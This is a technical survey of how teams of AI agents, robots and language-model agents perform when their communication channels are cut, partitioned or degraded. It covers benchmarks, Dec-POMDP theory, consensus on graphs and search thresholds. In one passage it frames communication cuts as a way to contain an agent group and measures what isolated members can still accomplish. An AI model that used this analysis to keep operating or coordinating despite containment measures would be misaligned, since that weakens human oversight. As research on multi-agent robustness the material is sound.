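# How groups of AI agents degrade when communication between them is cut

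## Agents, channels and what it means to cut them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An *agent collective* is a set of agents whose joint results depend on more than one of them, whether or not they share a goal or a controller. Most collectives rely on messages, which can fail because walls block radio, networks get congested or an operator deliberately switches off the link. Researchers in robotics, distributed computing and language-model engineering have all measured the effects of these failures, though they do not always mean the same thing by "no communication".

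*MEF-Explore* (Pongsirijinda, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes four robots searching a building. Each robot keeps its own map, a grid whose cells it marks as free, occupied or unknown, and drives toward the edge of the area it has explored. Two robots merge their maps when they come within a set range of each other, but exchange only their positions when they are farther apart. One robot could probably search the whole building given enough time, but the group is faster because a robot that has a teammate's map can skip the rooms the teammate has covered. A *channel* is any means by which one agent's information reaches another, and the map exchange is the channel that saves the most work here.

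Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same parts into notation for language models. A system is S = (A, E, C, Ω): a set of agents A, an environment E that they share, a communication topology C that lists who can pass information to whom, and an orchestration policy Ω that governs how the agents' outputs combine. Each agent has its own reasoning policy, tools, memory and rule for choosing the next action. Cutting communication deletes links from C but leaves A and E unchanged, so agents can still exchange information through the environment they share.

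### Four kinds of channel

Agents can message each other directly, as when one robot radios its map to another or one language model writes to another in a chat. They can also communicate through a coordinator. The robots in *PRoID* (2026) merge maps when they meet, but they also report to a base station, which combines everything it receives into one global map. A robot has to drive back into range to hand over its data and pick up the update. This takes time away from searching, but a robot that stays out has to search with an old map. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of language-model teams, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that a central coordinator keeps planning consistent but can become a single point of failure. If the agents have no direct links to each other, losing the coordinator isolates all of them at once.

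Agents that share storage, by contrast, don't need to address each other. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces a move from separate memories linked by messages toward common stores, such as shared documents and "blackboards" that every agent can read. At the AI company Anthropic, Carlini set 16 copies of the language model Claude to work on one code repository, as described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents had no coordinator and no other way to communicate, but they still produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. Banning messages would not have affected this project, whereas removing the repository would have taken away both the agents'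 only channel and the place where they assembled their work.

Agents can also learn by observing one another. For example, a robot that sees a teammate come out of a room learns something about the room. *Resilient robot teams* (2022) uses the term implicit communication for the deliberate form, in which the sender makes a gesture or places an object and the receiver detects it with its ordinary sensors. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of agents that learn by trial and error, compares this to ants laying scent trails. The drawback is that the receiver has to work out whether a change in its surroundings is a signal or a side effect of another agent's work. Groups that rely on such signals often score lower than groups that send explicit messages.

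Real systems mix these channels. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents experimental agent teams in which a lead agent assigns work, teammates write to each other directly, and everyone with the right tools can read a common task list. Each agent's mailbox is a file on disk, so even direct messages travel through storage. An operator who removed the messaging tool but left file access would cut only one of several channels.

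Which channels a cut removes therefore depends on what somebody actually switches off.

| Action | What stops | What can still carry information |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the chat tool | Direct messages, and a coordinator's orders if they travel as chat | Shared files, observation |
| Jam the radio | Direct messages, the base-station link, any storage that agents reach by radio | Cameras, marks left in the building |
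| Shut down the coordinator | Relayed messages, new assignments | Direct links, where the design includes them |
| Revoke access to shared files | Task lists, notes, mailboxes stored as files | Network messages, observation |
| Seal each agent in an environment of its own | All four channels | Nothing new; each agent keeps its instructions and memory |

Most experiments use a cut of the first type. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents in an online role-playing game. Its "no-communication" condition disables the chat and message tools, but the agents still receive a description of nearby terrain and characters every turn.

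### Ways a channel can fail

A *communication cut* stops all messages between some or all of the agents while each agent keeps running. A *degraded channel* still works, but poorly. Suppose one robot finishes exploring the third floor and reports it. With packet loss, the report never arrives and a second robot climbs the stairs unnecessarily. With delay, the report arrives when the second robot is already halfway up. With reduced bandwidth, only part of the report gets through, such as the robot's position without its map, as is normal for the robots in *MEF-Explore* when they are out of range. A report can also go stale. For example, the first robot reports that the east stairwell is open and the second receives this at once, but then somebody shuts the fire door and no correction follows.

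*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tests agents under six communication faults, using simulated tasks with four agents on a grid. Delay goes up to 500 milliseconds, at which point an agent acts on information 10 to 15 decisions old. Packet loss goes up to 80%, compared with the 5 to 30% the paper gives for real wireless links between robots. The benchmark also varies bandwidth, how old an agent's information about its teammates is, and the drift between agents' clocks. The sixth fault corrupts observations, so that teammates report things that are not there.

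Limited bandwidth and message loss pose different design problems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) points out that most work on constrained communication has dealt with bandwidth, where the problem is how to use a known, limited capacity. The sender can then put the important part first, but with loss, what gets through is random.

A full cut is sometimes the extreme case of degraded communication, but degraded messages can also do more harm than no messages. When Bansal and Gangwani reduced bandwidth by 100%, their navigating agents fell to exactly the score of agents with no messages. In their object-detection task, however, missing messages did no harm. Agents with no messages scored 95.8 on F1 (a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms), while agents that received stale or conflicting reports scored 14.0, because the system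 accepted any object that any agent reported and false reports accumulated.

A cut can also be a *partition*, which splits the group into parts that can communicate internally but not with each other. For example, a concrete floor might block communication between two robots upstairs and two in the basement. In complete isolation, every part has one member. Partitions and complete isolation can both be temporary. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) contrasts teams that schedule meetings at fixed times and places with teams that share data only when they meet by chance. Both kinds of team alternate between separation and reconnection, and how much work they duplicate depends on how old their last shared map is.

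### Silence by accident and silence by design

Some groups never expected to talk. The robots in *WiSER-X* (2024) explore without exchanging maps or plans, because the design assumes too little bandwidth for either. Each robot estimates the distance and direction of its teammates from light radio signals. It also decides for itself when to stop, by estimating how much of the area the team has covered, and the design allows for a robot that breaks down and takes its map with it. (Even this group is not entirely silent. A jammer would take away the signals that the estimates rest on.)

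In the navigation task in *AgentComm-Bench*, a coordinator holds the list of places that each agent should visit and sends the targets as messages. When the messages stop, the agents have no targets and wander at random. If the designers had given each agent the three targets at the start, cutting communication would presumably have done little harm. Cutting communication in a group that relies on messages measures that reliance, and it usually understates what the group could do without messages if it had been prepared to work that way.

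A team's label does not always show which case it belongs to. Kim and colleagues include an "independent" team whose members never contact one another, but each member still has an open channel to an aggregator, which joins their answers.

### Four comparisons and two ratios

Any test needs to compare the score of a group that can't communicate with three others: the same group with full communication, a single agent that has the whole task with all its information and tools, and agents that act at random. Shu and colleagues report all four scores for teams running Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The team with full communication completed 52.0% of tasks, the team without chat 22.9%, one agent holding every role and item 28.6%, and agents acting at random 5.7%.

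Teams with "full communication" can differ in how well they use it. When Shu and colleagues let one agent read every message and coordinate the other agents, success rose from 52.0% to 60.0%, so the ordinary team was not making full use of its channel.

Experimenters are most likely to leave out the single-agent figure. In *AgentWorld*, one agent with everything did slightly better than a whole team that could not talk. The difference may be only two tasks, since the three lower percentages fit 2, 8 and 10 successes in 35 tasks, the size of a subset that Shu and colleagues used in other tests. Kim and colleagues offer a clearer case, because they gave the single agent as many reasoning steps as the team had in total. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in Minecraft, the single agent averaged 0.568, their best communicating team 0.346 and the independent team 0.170. Anyone who saw only the two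 team scores would conclude that messages doubled the score and that the group was worth having.

*Retention* puts the effect of a cut into one number:

retention = score after the cut ÷ score before the cut

Bansal and Gangwani report the complement, the percentage of the original score that disappears. The trouble with both is that some of the score may be luck. *Floor-adjusted retention* subtracts the random score first:

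floor-adjusted retention = (score after − random score) ÷ (score before − random score)

Suppose a hypothetical group scores 80 before a cut and 40 after it, on a task where random action scores 20. Its retention is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, and its floor-adjusted retention is (40 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 33%. For *AgentWorld*, the two figures are 44% and 37%.

The adjustment can matter far more than that. In the search task of *AgentComm-Bench*, four agents looking for hidden targets find 26.8% of them with messages and 20.7% without. Unadjusted retention is 77%, but floor-adjusted retention is zero, because the agents without messages move at random and 20.7% is therefore the random score. The adjusted figure is also sensitive to small errors here. Only 6.1 points separate the full score from the floor, so an error of one point in the score without messages would shift the result by 16 percentage points.

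Neither ratio corrects for the choice of task. The navigation agents in the same benchmark drop from 96.7% of their targets to 3.6%, a retention of about 4%, because the experimenters made messages the only source of targets. The object-detection agents retain 100% because each already detects objects reliably in its own quarter of the scene and has nothing to gain from the others. Neither result is much evidence of how fragile teams are in general. *AgentWorld*'s annotators also wrote every task so that no single member had the skills or resources to finish it, so its 44% retention should not be generalized to team tasks that weren't chosen for interdependence.

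Even on a fair task, a single score mixes what the group loses with what each member keeps. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. In a survival game, it scores joint achievements, such as two agents mining the same rock at the same moment, apart from ordinary progress. Without messages, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the available reward for coordination. Its reward for ordinary progress fell from 13.8% to 11.6%, a change small enough to be noise over ten runs. A team of Gemma 4 agents, a smaller model from Google, lost more than half of its coordination score (8.8% to 3.8%) and made slightly more ordinary progress than it had with messages. Ordinary progress may be the more important measure for anyone who hopes to contain a group by cutting its communication,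 since it shows what the members can still do when they no longer coordinate.

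## What messages contribute to a team's decisions

Experiments such as *AgentWorld* and *AgentComm-Bench* measure what one team loses when its messages stop, so their results depend on how good the team is as well as how useful the messages are. Decision theorists separate the value of the messages from the quality of the team by working out the best score any team could reach on a task with and without messages.

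### A team that can only observe

Most of this work uses the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defined the model. The paper first appeared in 2000, and a longer journal version followed in 2002. A standard test problem called Dec-Tiger illustrates the model. Two agents stand in front of two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other.

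- S is the set of states. Here there are two: the tiger is on the left or on the right.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: open the left door, open the right door, or listen.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can make: a growl from the left or from the right.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability that state s turns into s′ when the agents take those actions. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and opening a door restarts the game with the tiger in a random place.
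- O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′) is the probability of each combination of observations.
- R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is one reward that the whole team shares.
- T is the number of steps, which is called the horizon.

An agent that listens hears the tiger's growl from the wrong side 15% of the time in the version in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014), and 25% of the time in the version in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026). In the 2026 version, the team gains 20 if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. It loses 2 for each step in which both listen.

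A policy for agent i is a rule δᵢ that turns the agent's own history of observations into an action. A joint policy δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) contains one such rule per agent, and its value V(δ) is the expected sum of rewards over the T steps. The agents can choose their rules together before the task begins, but during the task no agent can use anything that only its teammates have seen. Two agents that have heard different growls will hold different beliefs about the tiger, and *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to this difference.

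Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, a paper that dates from 2002, add messages to the model. At every step each agent makes an observation, sends a message, takes in what the others sent and only then acts. The *value of communication* is a difference between two optima:

value of communication = best expected reward with messages − best expected reward without messages

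(Silence doesn't need a model of its own. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) treats it as the case in which a message costs infinitely much.)

The "best without messages" is the performance of a team that planned to work without messages and agreed on every useful rule in advance. A team that planned to talk and then unexpectedly loses its channel can't do better than that, and will often do worse. So if a team was making perfect use of its messages, an unexpected cut will lower its performance by at least the value of communication.

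### Four doors and two bits

Suppose two agents must each choose one of four doors, and they score only if they choose the same one. If each picks at random, the chance that both pick any given door is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. There are four doors, so they succeed 25% of the time. Three agents all choose the same door one time in 16, and ten agents do so about once in 262,000 attempts.

Agents can solve the problem with a message, since one agent can announce its door. They can also solve it with a *convention*, a rule they share beforehand, such as "always take the leftmost door". A group of any size that shares this convention succeeds 100% of the time with or without messages, so the value of communication in this task is zero. Whether real agents have such a rule, and where it would come from, are separate questions.

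Now suppose that each agent sees the result of a coin flip that the other can't see. Agent 1 sees the bit x and agent 2 sees the bit y. Both must state whether the bits are the same or different, and they score only if both are right. Without messages, agent 1 has four possible strategies: always answer "same", always answer "different", answer "same" only when x is 0, or answer "same" only when x is 1. Each is right half the time, because y is equally likely to match x or not, whatever x is. Choosing among the four at random gives the same result. The team can't be right more often than agent 1 is, so it can't succeed more than 50% of the time without messages. If each agent sends its bit to the other, both know the answer and the team's success rate rises to 100%.

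A convention still helps a little here. Two agents that guess independently are both right only 25% of the time. If they agree beforehand to always answer "different", they are right together or wrong together, and the score doubles to 50%. No agreement can raise the score further, because the missing fact didn't exist when they made the agreement. If only agent 1 sends its bit, agent 2 knows the answer, but agent 1 is still guessing, so the score stays at 50%.

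So conventions can replace messages about what to do together, but not messages carrying private information that the right action depends on. Bansal and Gangwani's navigating agents are closer to the door example than to the bit example, since the designers could have assigned the targets in advance.

In many tasks, messages help with some decisions but not others. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, work from 2004) describes two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. The robots can't see each other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. If they can meet in only one place, such as the lander that brought them, each robot takes its quickest route there and messages would add nothing. If there are several possible places, the robots can agree on one beforehand. But if one robot then gets stuck, a different meeting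 place might be quicker for both, and its partner won't know that without a message.

Dec-Tiger shows how much a mismatch can reduce a team's reward. Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door that seems safe. With 25% errors, both hear correctly 56.25% of the time, both hear wrongly 6.25% of the time, and they open different doors the other 37.5% of the time. The average reward for opening is 0.5625 × 20 − 0.0625 × 50 − 0.375 × 100, or about −29. If the agents can compare what they heard, they open a door only when they agree. They are then right 90% of the time, and the average reward for opening is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. Without messages, they have to listen for more steps and still can't rule out a mismatch.

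### Why messages cannot hurt an ideal team

Messages cannot lower the best score a team can achieve, because the team can ignore them and follow the policy that is best without communication. For the same reason, delaying messages cannot raise that score, since a team that receives them early can wait before using them.

Pynadath and Tambe proved that sending every observation at every step is at least as good as any other way of communicating, provided that messages are free and arrive instantly and correctly, the agents remember everything, and they all know the same model of the task. An agent that has everyone's observations can calculate what messages its teammates would have sent under any other scheme, including one in which agents stay silent, summarize or lie. It can then work out what it would have believed and done after receiving those messages. If every agent then does what it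 would have done, the team behaves exactly as it would have under the other scheme and gets the same expected reward.

Goldman and Zilberstein also concluded that if the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than a plain exchange of observations. Orders, promises and feedback add nothing, because ideal agents with the same information can work out the same plan. In language-model teams, by contrast, a lead agent may spend much of its time writing instructions.

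When each message reduces a team's reward, the team can lose by sending too many. Pynadath and Tambe simulated two helicopters crossing enemy territory with a radar somewhere on the route. The transport flies low, at half speed, until it knows that its escort has destroyed the radar. The escort can report this at a penalty, or the transport may notice for itself. They varied the penalty and the transport's chance of noticing over 121 combinations, and compared fixed rules with a policy that weighs the penalty and benefit of each report. On average, always reporting lost 0.161 in expected reward, and never reporting lost 0.160.

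When the transport was likely to notice the radar's destruction, the best policy was for the escort to destroy the radar, wait one step, work out from the transport's position whether it was still flying slowly, and then send a report only if it was.

### How hard it is to plan for silence

Agents that can't communicate each need a plan for every sequence of observations they might make. In Dec-Tiger, a two-agent problem, each agent makes one of two observations per step, so over three steps it has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points. With three possible actions at each point, an agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million joint policies. Over four steps, the pair has more than 200 trillion.

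Clever search can skip most joint policies, but no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This follows from a proof by Bernstein and colleagues, which covers two or more agents and a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. They showed that deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward is then *NEXP-complete*. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, something like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

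The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. Each agent gets a random position on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it without seeing the other agent's position. The team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules, for instance if the agents name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighboring positions. To guarantee they never lose a point, both agents must have memorized the same valid tiling of the whole grid. This tiling is a convention, so finding the best convention can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

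Messages that are instant and carry no penalty remove much of this difficulty. The agents lose nothing by sharing every observation, so one planner can use all their observations to choose all their actions. Pynadath and Tambe showed that the problem then reduces to planning for a single agent that sees only part of its world. That problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It is still hard in the worst case, but probably much less so than planning without messages. Al-Husseini and colleagues planned ten steps of Dec-Tiger in under a second with penalty-free communication and in 271 seconds without it.

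The result also depends on what the agents can see, as Pynadath and Tambe's classification shows.

| What the agents observe | Planning without messages | Planning with free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the full state only if they combine their observations | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, the agents see only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
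| No agent sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A computer can solve P-complete problems in polynomial time. It probably can't solve NP-complete problems that fast, but it can check a proposed solution quickly. Messages make no difference to an ideal team in the top and bottom rows, because the agents all know everything or all know nothing. In the middle rows, adding a penalty for sending messages makes the problem as hard again as it is without messages, because the penalty might be so high that the team never sends any.

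### Why difficulty does not predict the loss

The complexity class of a planning problem need not be related to how much a team loses when communication is cut. The class describes how planning time grows across a whole family of problems, while the loss from a cut is measured on one task. In the tiling task, a silent team that has memorized a valid tiling never loses a point, so communication adds nothing, even though finding that tiling may be practically impossible. In the two-bit task, each agent has only four silent strategies, few enough to check by hand, yet a cut halves the score. Pynadath and Tambe note that removing all of a team's sensors makes planning easier (it moves the problem from NEXP to NP), although the team would probably earn less.

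Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the exact optimum with and without communication for several standard tasks.

| Task | Steps | Best without messages | Best with free messages | Value of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 12.22 | 47.72 | 35.50 |
| Firefighting, two agents and three houses | 3 | −5.74 | −5.72 | 0.01 |
| Pushing boxes to a goal | 3 | 66.08 | 66.81 | 0.73 |
| Medical evacuation at sea | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 0.02 |
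| Medical evacuation at sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.62 | 3.35 |

All of these are Dec-POMDPs, yet silence costs an ideal team 74% of its score in Dec-Tiger and about 1% in box pushing. (Retention is no use for the firefighters. Their rewards are negative, so dividing one score by the other gives slightly more than 100% even though the silent team does worse.)

In the evacuation task, communication is about 200 times as valuable over seven steps as over six. An aircraft and a boat must both be present to pick up a patient and again to deliver the patient to a hospital. A joint pickup earns 5 points and a joint delivery earns 12, while an attempt by one vehicle alone loses 6 and every step loses 0.3. Over six steps the best teams score about 3.2, which equals one pickup minus six step penalties (5 − 6 × 0.3). A seventh step apparently gives them time to make the delivery too, but each vehicle then needs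 to know whether the other has arrived.

Al-Husseini and colleagues also tried a link that works only when one vehicle has reached the site and the other is one cell away. With seven steps, the vehicles scored 6.36 of the possible 6.62. Nearly all the channel's value came from a few moments when one vehicle's private information changed what the other should do.

### Why real agents can do worse with messages

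Language models often fail to ignore messages that they should. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, gave groups of three models the same questions and took a majority vote, then repeated the vote after the models had read one another's answers and reasoning for two rounds. On a test of common sense, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of models, although several of the drops were within the margin of error. The largest drop came on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Models frequently abandoned correct answers to agree with the others. The models were small and are now well out of date, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

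Six of the ten line-ups did improve on grade-school mathematics, which the Dec-POMDP can't explain. Every model saw the same question, so none had private information and an ideal team would have gained nothing by talking. But the Dec-POMDP assumes that agents draw every conclusion their observations support. Real agents make mistakes in reasoning, and reading another agent's working can correct them. Messages can therefore help real agents more than the theory predicts, though they can also help less.

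Agents can also fail to send the information that matters. For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 tasks that resemble the two-bit problem but are written in ordinary language. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The facts all four know favor the wrong places. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two have facts that together show the tunnel is blocked. The team has good reason to pick the hill only if the agents pool these facts.

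Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, a GPT-4.1 team's accuracy rose from 0.8% before discussion to 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Discussion closed less than a third of the gap between the team's initial accuracy and the single agent's, and the team mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

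The models could use the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues ran 18 tasks in which every agent had to disclose everything in its first message, much as in the policy Pynadath and Tambe's theorem supports, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A less strict protocol, in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, raised accuracy to 80.0%. Cutting the channel would have lowered the original team's accuracy on these tasks by at most 3.7 points, but the same models would have lost most of their accuracy if they had been using the better protocol.

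## How many links a group needs

Pynadath and Tambe's theorems compare a team whose members all hear one another with a team whose members hear nothing. In many real failures, some links break while others keep working. Researchers study these cases by treating the group as a *graph*, with a node for each agent and a link between any two agents that can exchange messages directly. An agent's *communication degree* is its number of links. The graph is connected if a message can get from any agent to any other, through intermediaries if necessary, and a partition leaves it disconnected.

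How many links a group can lose depends heavily on the task. A group that has to combine information from all its members can fail after losing a single link, while a group that is searching for an answer may lose most of its links before its performance noticeably drops.

### Agreeing on an average

Suppose six sensors need to agree on the average of their readings, but each can talk to only a few others. They can do this by repeated averaging. In every round, each agent compares its number with its neighbors' numbers and moves part of the way toward them:

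new number = old number + ε × (sum of the gaps to its neighbors' numbers)

The step size ε is a small positive constant. For the whole group, the rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists every agent's number after t rounds and row i of the matrix W gives the weight of each agent's number in agent i's next number. W equals I − εL, where I is the identity matrix and L is the *Laplacian*. L has each agent's degree on its diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere.

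Whatever one agent gains across a link, its neighbor loses, so the total never changes. If the agents settle on one number, it must be the average of the starting readings. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) proves that they settle on this average if the graph is connected and ε is less than 1 divided by the largest number of links any agent has.

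Suppose three agents in one room have readings of 0, 0 and 3, and three in another have readings of 6, 6 and 9. Each agent is linked to the other two in its room, and one link between the rooms, a *bridge*, joins the agent at 3 to an agent at 6. With ε = 1/4, the agent at 3 moves to 3 + ¼ × (−3 − 3 + 3) = 2.25 in the first round. After 31 rounds, all six agents are within 0.1 of the true average, 4.

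If the bridge fails at the start, the agents in the first room settle at 1 and those in the second at 7. They get within 0.1 of those values in only three rounds. The agents in each room then all agree, so none of them can tell from its neighbors' numbers that the answer is wrong, and running more rounds doesn't correct it.

The speed of agreement depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, called the *algebraic connectivity* and written λ₂. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. Kar and Moura (2007) note in *Sensor Networks with Random Links* that L has one zero eigenvalue for each separate part of the graph, so λ₂ drops to zero when the graph splits. In the long run, each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by 1 − ελ₂. With the bridge in place, λ₂ is about 0.44, so the disagreement shrinks by 11% per round and halves about every six rounds. If all six agents were linked to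 each other, λ₂ would be 6, and with ε = 1/6 they would all reach 4 in one round.

Where the links are can matter more than how many there are. *Stochastic versus deterministic consensus dynamics on graphs* (2019) compares two graphs of 20 nodes, and the one with more links has the lower λ₂ because only one link joins its two halves. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 agents with 300 links. When some of the links ran to distant agents chosen at random, the group reached agreement more than 22 times as fast as when every agent talked only to its six nearest neighbors. A nearest-neighbor network needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed.

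Extra links can also do harm if messages arrive late. In the continuous-time version of the averaging rule, the numbers settle only if the delay is below π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of L. Networks with highly connected hubs tend to have a large λₙ, so they tolerate less delay.

### Random links, bridges and coordinators

The six sensors have seven links. Two of the links do not touch the bridge, and losing either one leaves λ₂ unchanged. Losing any of the four that do touch it slows the group, whose disagreement then halves every eight rounds instead of every six. Losing the bridge itself stops the group from reaching the right answer. A random failure would hit the bridge one time in seven, but an attacker with a map of the network would target it.

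The bridge has to stay down, though. Kar and Moura let every link fail at random in each round, with its own probability. They proved that the group still converges on the average if and only if the average graph is connected, which here means that the links that work at least some of the time connect everyone. If the bridge worked in only one round out of ten, the gap between the rooms would halve about every 43 rounds on average, but both rooms would still end up at 4. (Their model assumes that a failed link fails in both directions. With one-way losses, a group can agree on a number that isn't the average.)

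The engineer Paul Baran studied a harsher case at RAND, a US research institute, while designing a communications network to survive a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he simulated a grid of 324 stations and counted the survivors that could still reach the largest surviving group. With about three times the minimum number of links, almost no surviving stations lost contact with that group, even after very heavy attacks on the stations. With all stations working, links that were down half the time did little harm. But beyond certain sharp break-points, the network deteriorated rapidly.

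Baran's stations could use any route that still existed. When he gave each pair of stations three fixed routes instead, even slightly unreliable parts caused a marked loss. So spare links are much less useful to agents that can't find new routes through them.

Language-model teams often have no spare links. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs on 100 tasks. In the first, messages pass from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, then to an agent that decides. In the second, a supervisor hands the task to the worker and judges the result. The third adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent, but is otherwise the same as the first. Under a mix of lost, late and damaged messages, the first two designs succeeded 3.3% and 3.2% of the time, and the third succeeded 53.0% of the time.

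The extra link helped only when it already carried what the deciding agent needed. It raised success by 66.5 percentage points when the worker's evidence failed to reach the verifier, but changed it by less than one point when the fault came before the worker had any evidence to send. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every path that carried the evidence, the team failed in all 18 runs.

In a star network, every agent is linked only to a central coordinator. A broken link cuts off one agent, but losing the coordinator isolates them all. They may also lose the plan if only the coordinator had it.

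In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) crashed at least one agent during every task in three existing language-model systems, arranged as a star, a chain and a tree. None of the three finished any task. Their own system, PANDA, which replaces crashed agents, produced an answer every time. The test doesn't isolate the effect of losing a coordinator, since any agent could crash. In case the coordinator crashes, Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest that it save its plan and progress with another agent, so that a replacement can continue from there.

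Replacement depends on communication too. PANDA's agents ping each other and declare an agent dead if it doesn't answer them directly or through others. A partition would look much like a mass crash from either side, and each side could recruit replacements only from its own members. (Databases often deal with this by letting only a side with a majority continue.)

### Four kinds of search

Averaging is unusually fragile because the answer depends on every reading. In a search, one agent finding the answer may be enough. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how many neighbors each agent needs in such a search.

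In their model, a hypothesis is a set of *literals*, each of which gives one answer to one question, such as "input 3 is set to high". In every round, an agent tests some of its hypotheses and exchanges results with its neighbors. It deletes the hypotheses that the results rule out, then extends each survivor in several ways by adding one more literal. Wrong hypotheses therefore multiply like an infection, and test results kill them off. The *critical communication degree*, d_c, is the number of neighbors above which wrong hypotheses die out faster than they multiply. (In physics, an absorbing state is one that a system can't leave. Here it is the state in which no wrong hypotheses remain.)

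Whether d_c exists depends on how much one result reveals about other hypotheses, and Zheng and colleagues distinguish four types of search.

A *needle* search is like guessing a password. A wrong guess rules out only itself and doesn't branch into new guesses, so there is no threshold. Messages can only prevent duplicate work. Suppose 40 agents are looking for one of 1,000 passwords and each has time for 25 guesses. They are certain to find it if they never repeat a guess, but have about a 64% chance if each guesses at random without hearing from the others. They could also avoid repeats without messages by dividing the list beforehand.

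In a *chain* search, each experiment reveals what the next one should be, as when each file in a series gives the location of the next. If there are ten steps and an agent can do one per round, forty agents need ten rounds, the same as one agent, however much they communicate. The threshold is therefore zero if the group has at least ten rounds and infinite if it has fewer. This assumes that every agent can do every step. In the first design Zhou and colleagues tested, each step belonged to a different specialist, so one lost handoff could stop the chain.

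A *hierarchical* search narrows from coarse to fine, as when engineers trace a fault to a subsystem, then a component, then a part. A result rules out only the branch below it. As the agents spread over more branches, each agent's results become less relevant to the others.

In a *factorizable* search, the same literal, such as "input 3 is set to high", appears in many hypotheses. If one agent shows that a literal is wrong, every agent that hears this can delete all hypotheses containing it. Messages can save the most work in this type of search.

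### Working out the threshold

Let m be the number of tests per agent per round, and let qₜ be the probability that one reported result rules out a given wrong hypothesis in round t. A hypothesis survives the results from one neighbor with probability 1 − mqₜ, and those from d neighbors with probability (1 − mqₜ)ᵈ. Each survivor then branches into b new hypotheses, so the number of wrong hypotheses changes by a factor of about

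rₜ = b(1 − mqₜ)ᵈ

in each round. The threshold is the value of d at which these factors, multiplied together over the whole search, equal 1. If mqₜ is small, this gives

d_c ≈ (T − 1) ln b ÷ [m(q₁ + q₂ + … + q₍T−1₎)]

where T is the number of rounds and ln is the natural logarithm.

In a hierarchical search, qₜ is 1/bᵗ. The sum of the q's levels off while the branching continues, so deeper searches need more neighbors. With b = 2 and m = 1, each extra round eventually adds a little over half a neighbor to the threshold. In a group of 40, nobody can have more than 39 neighbors, so even full communication would no longer be enough after about 70 rounds.

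In a factorizable search, a hypothesis in round t contains t of the L possible literals, so qₜ is about t/L. The q's then add up to T(T − 1)/(2L), and the formula becomes

d_c ≈ 2L ln b ÷ (mT)

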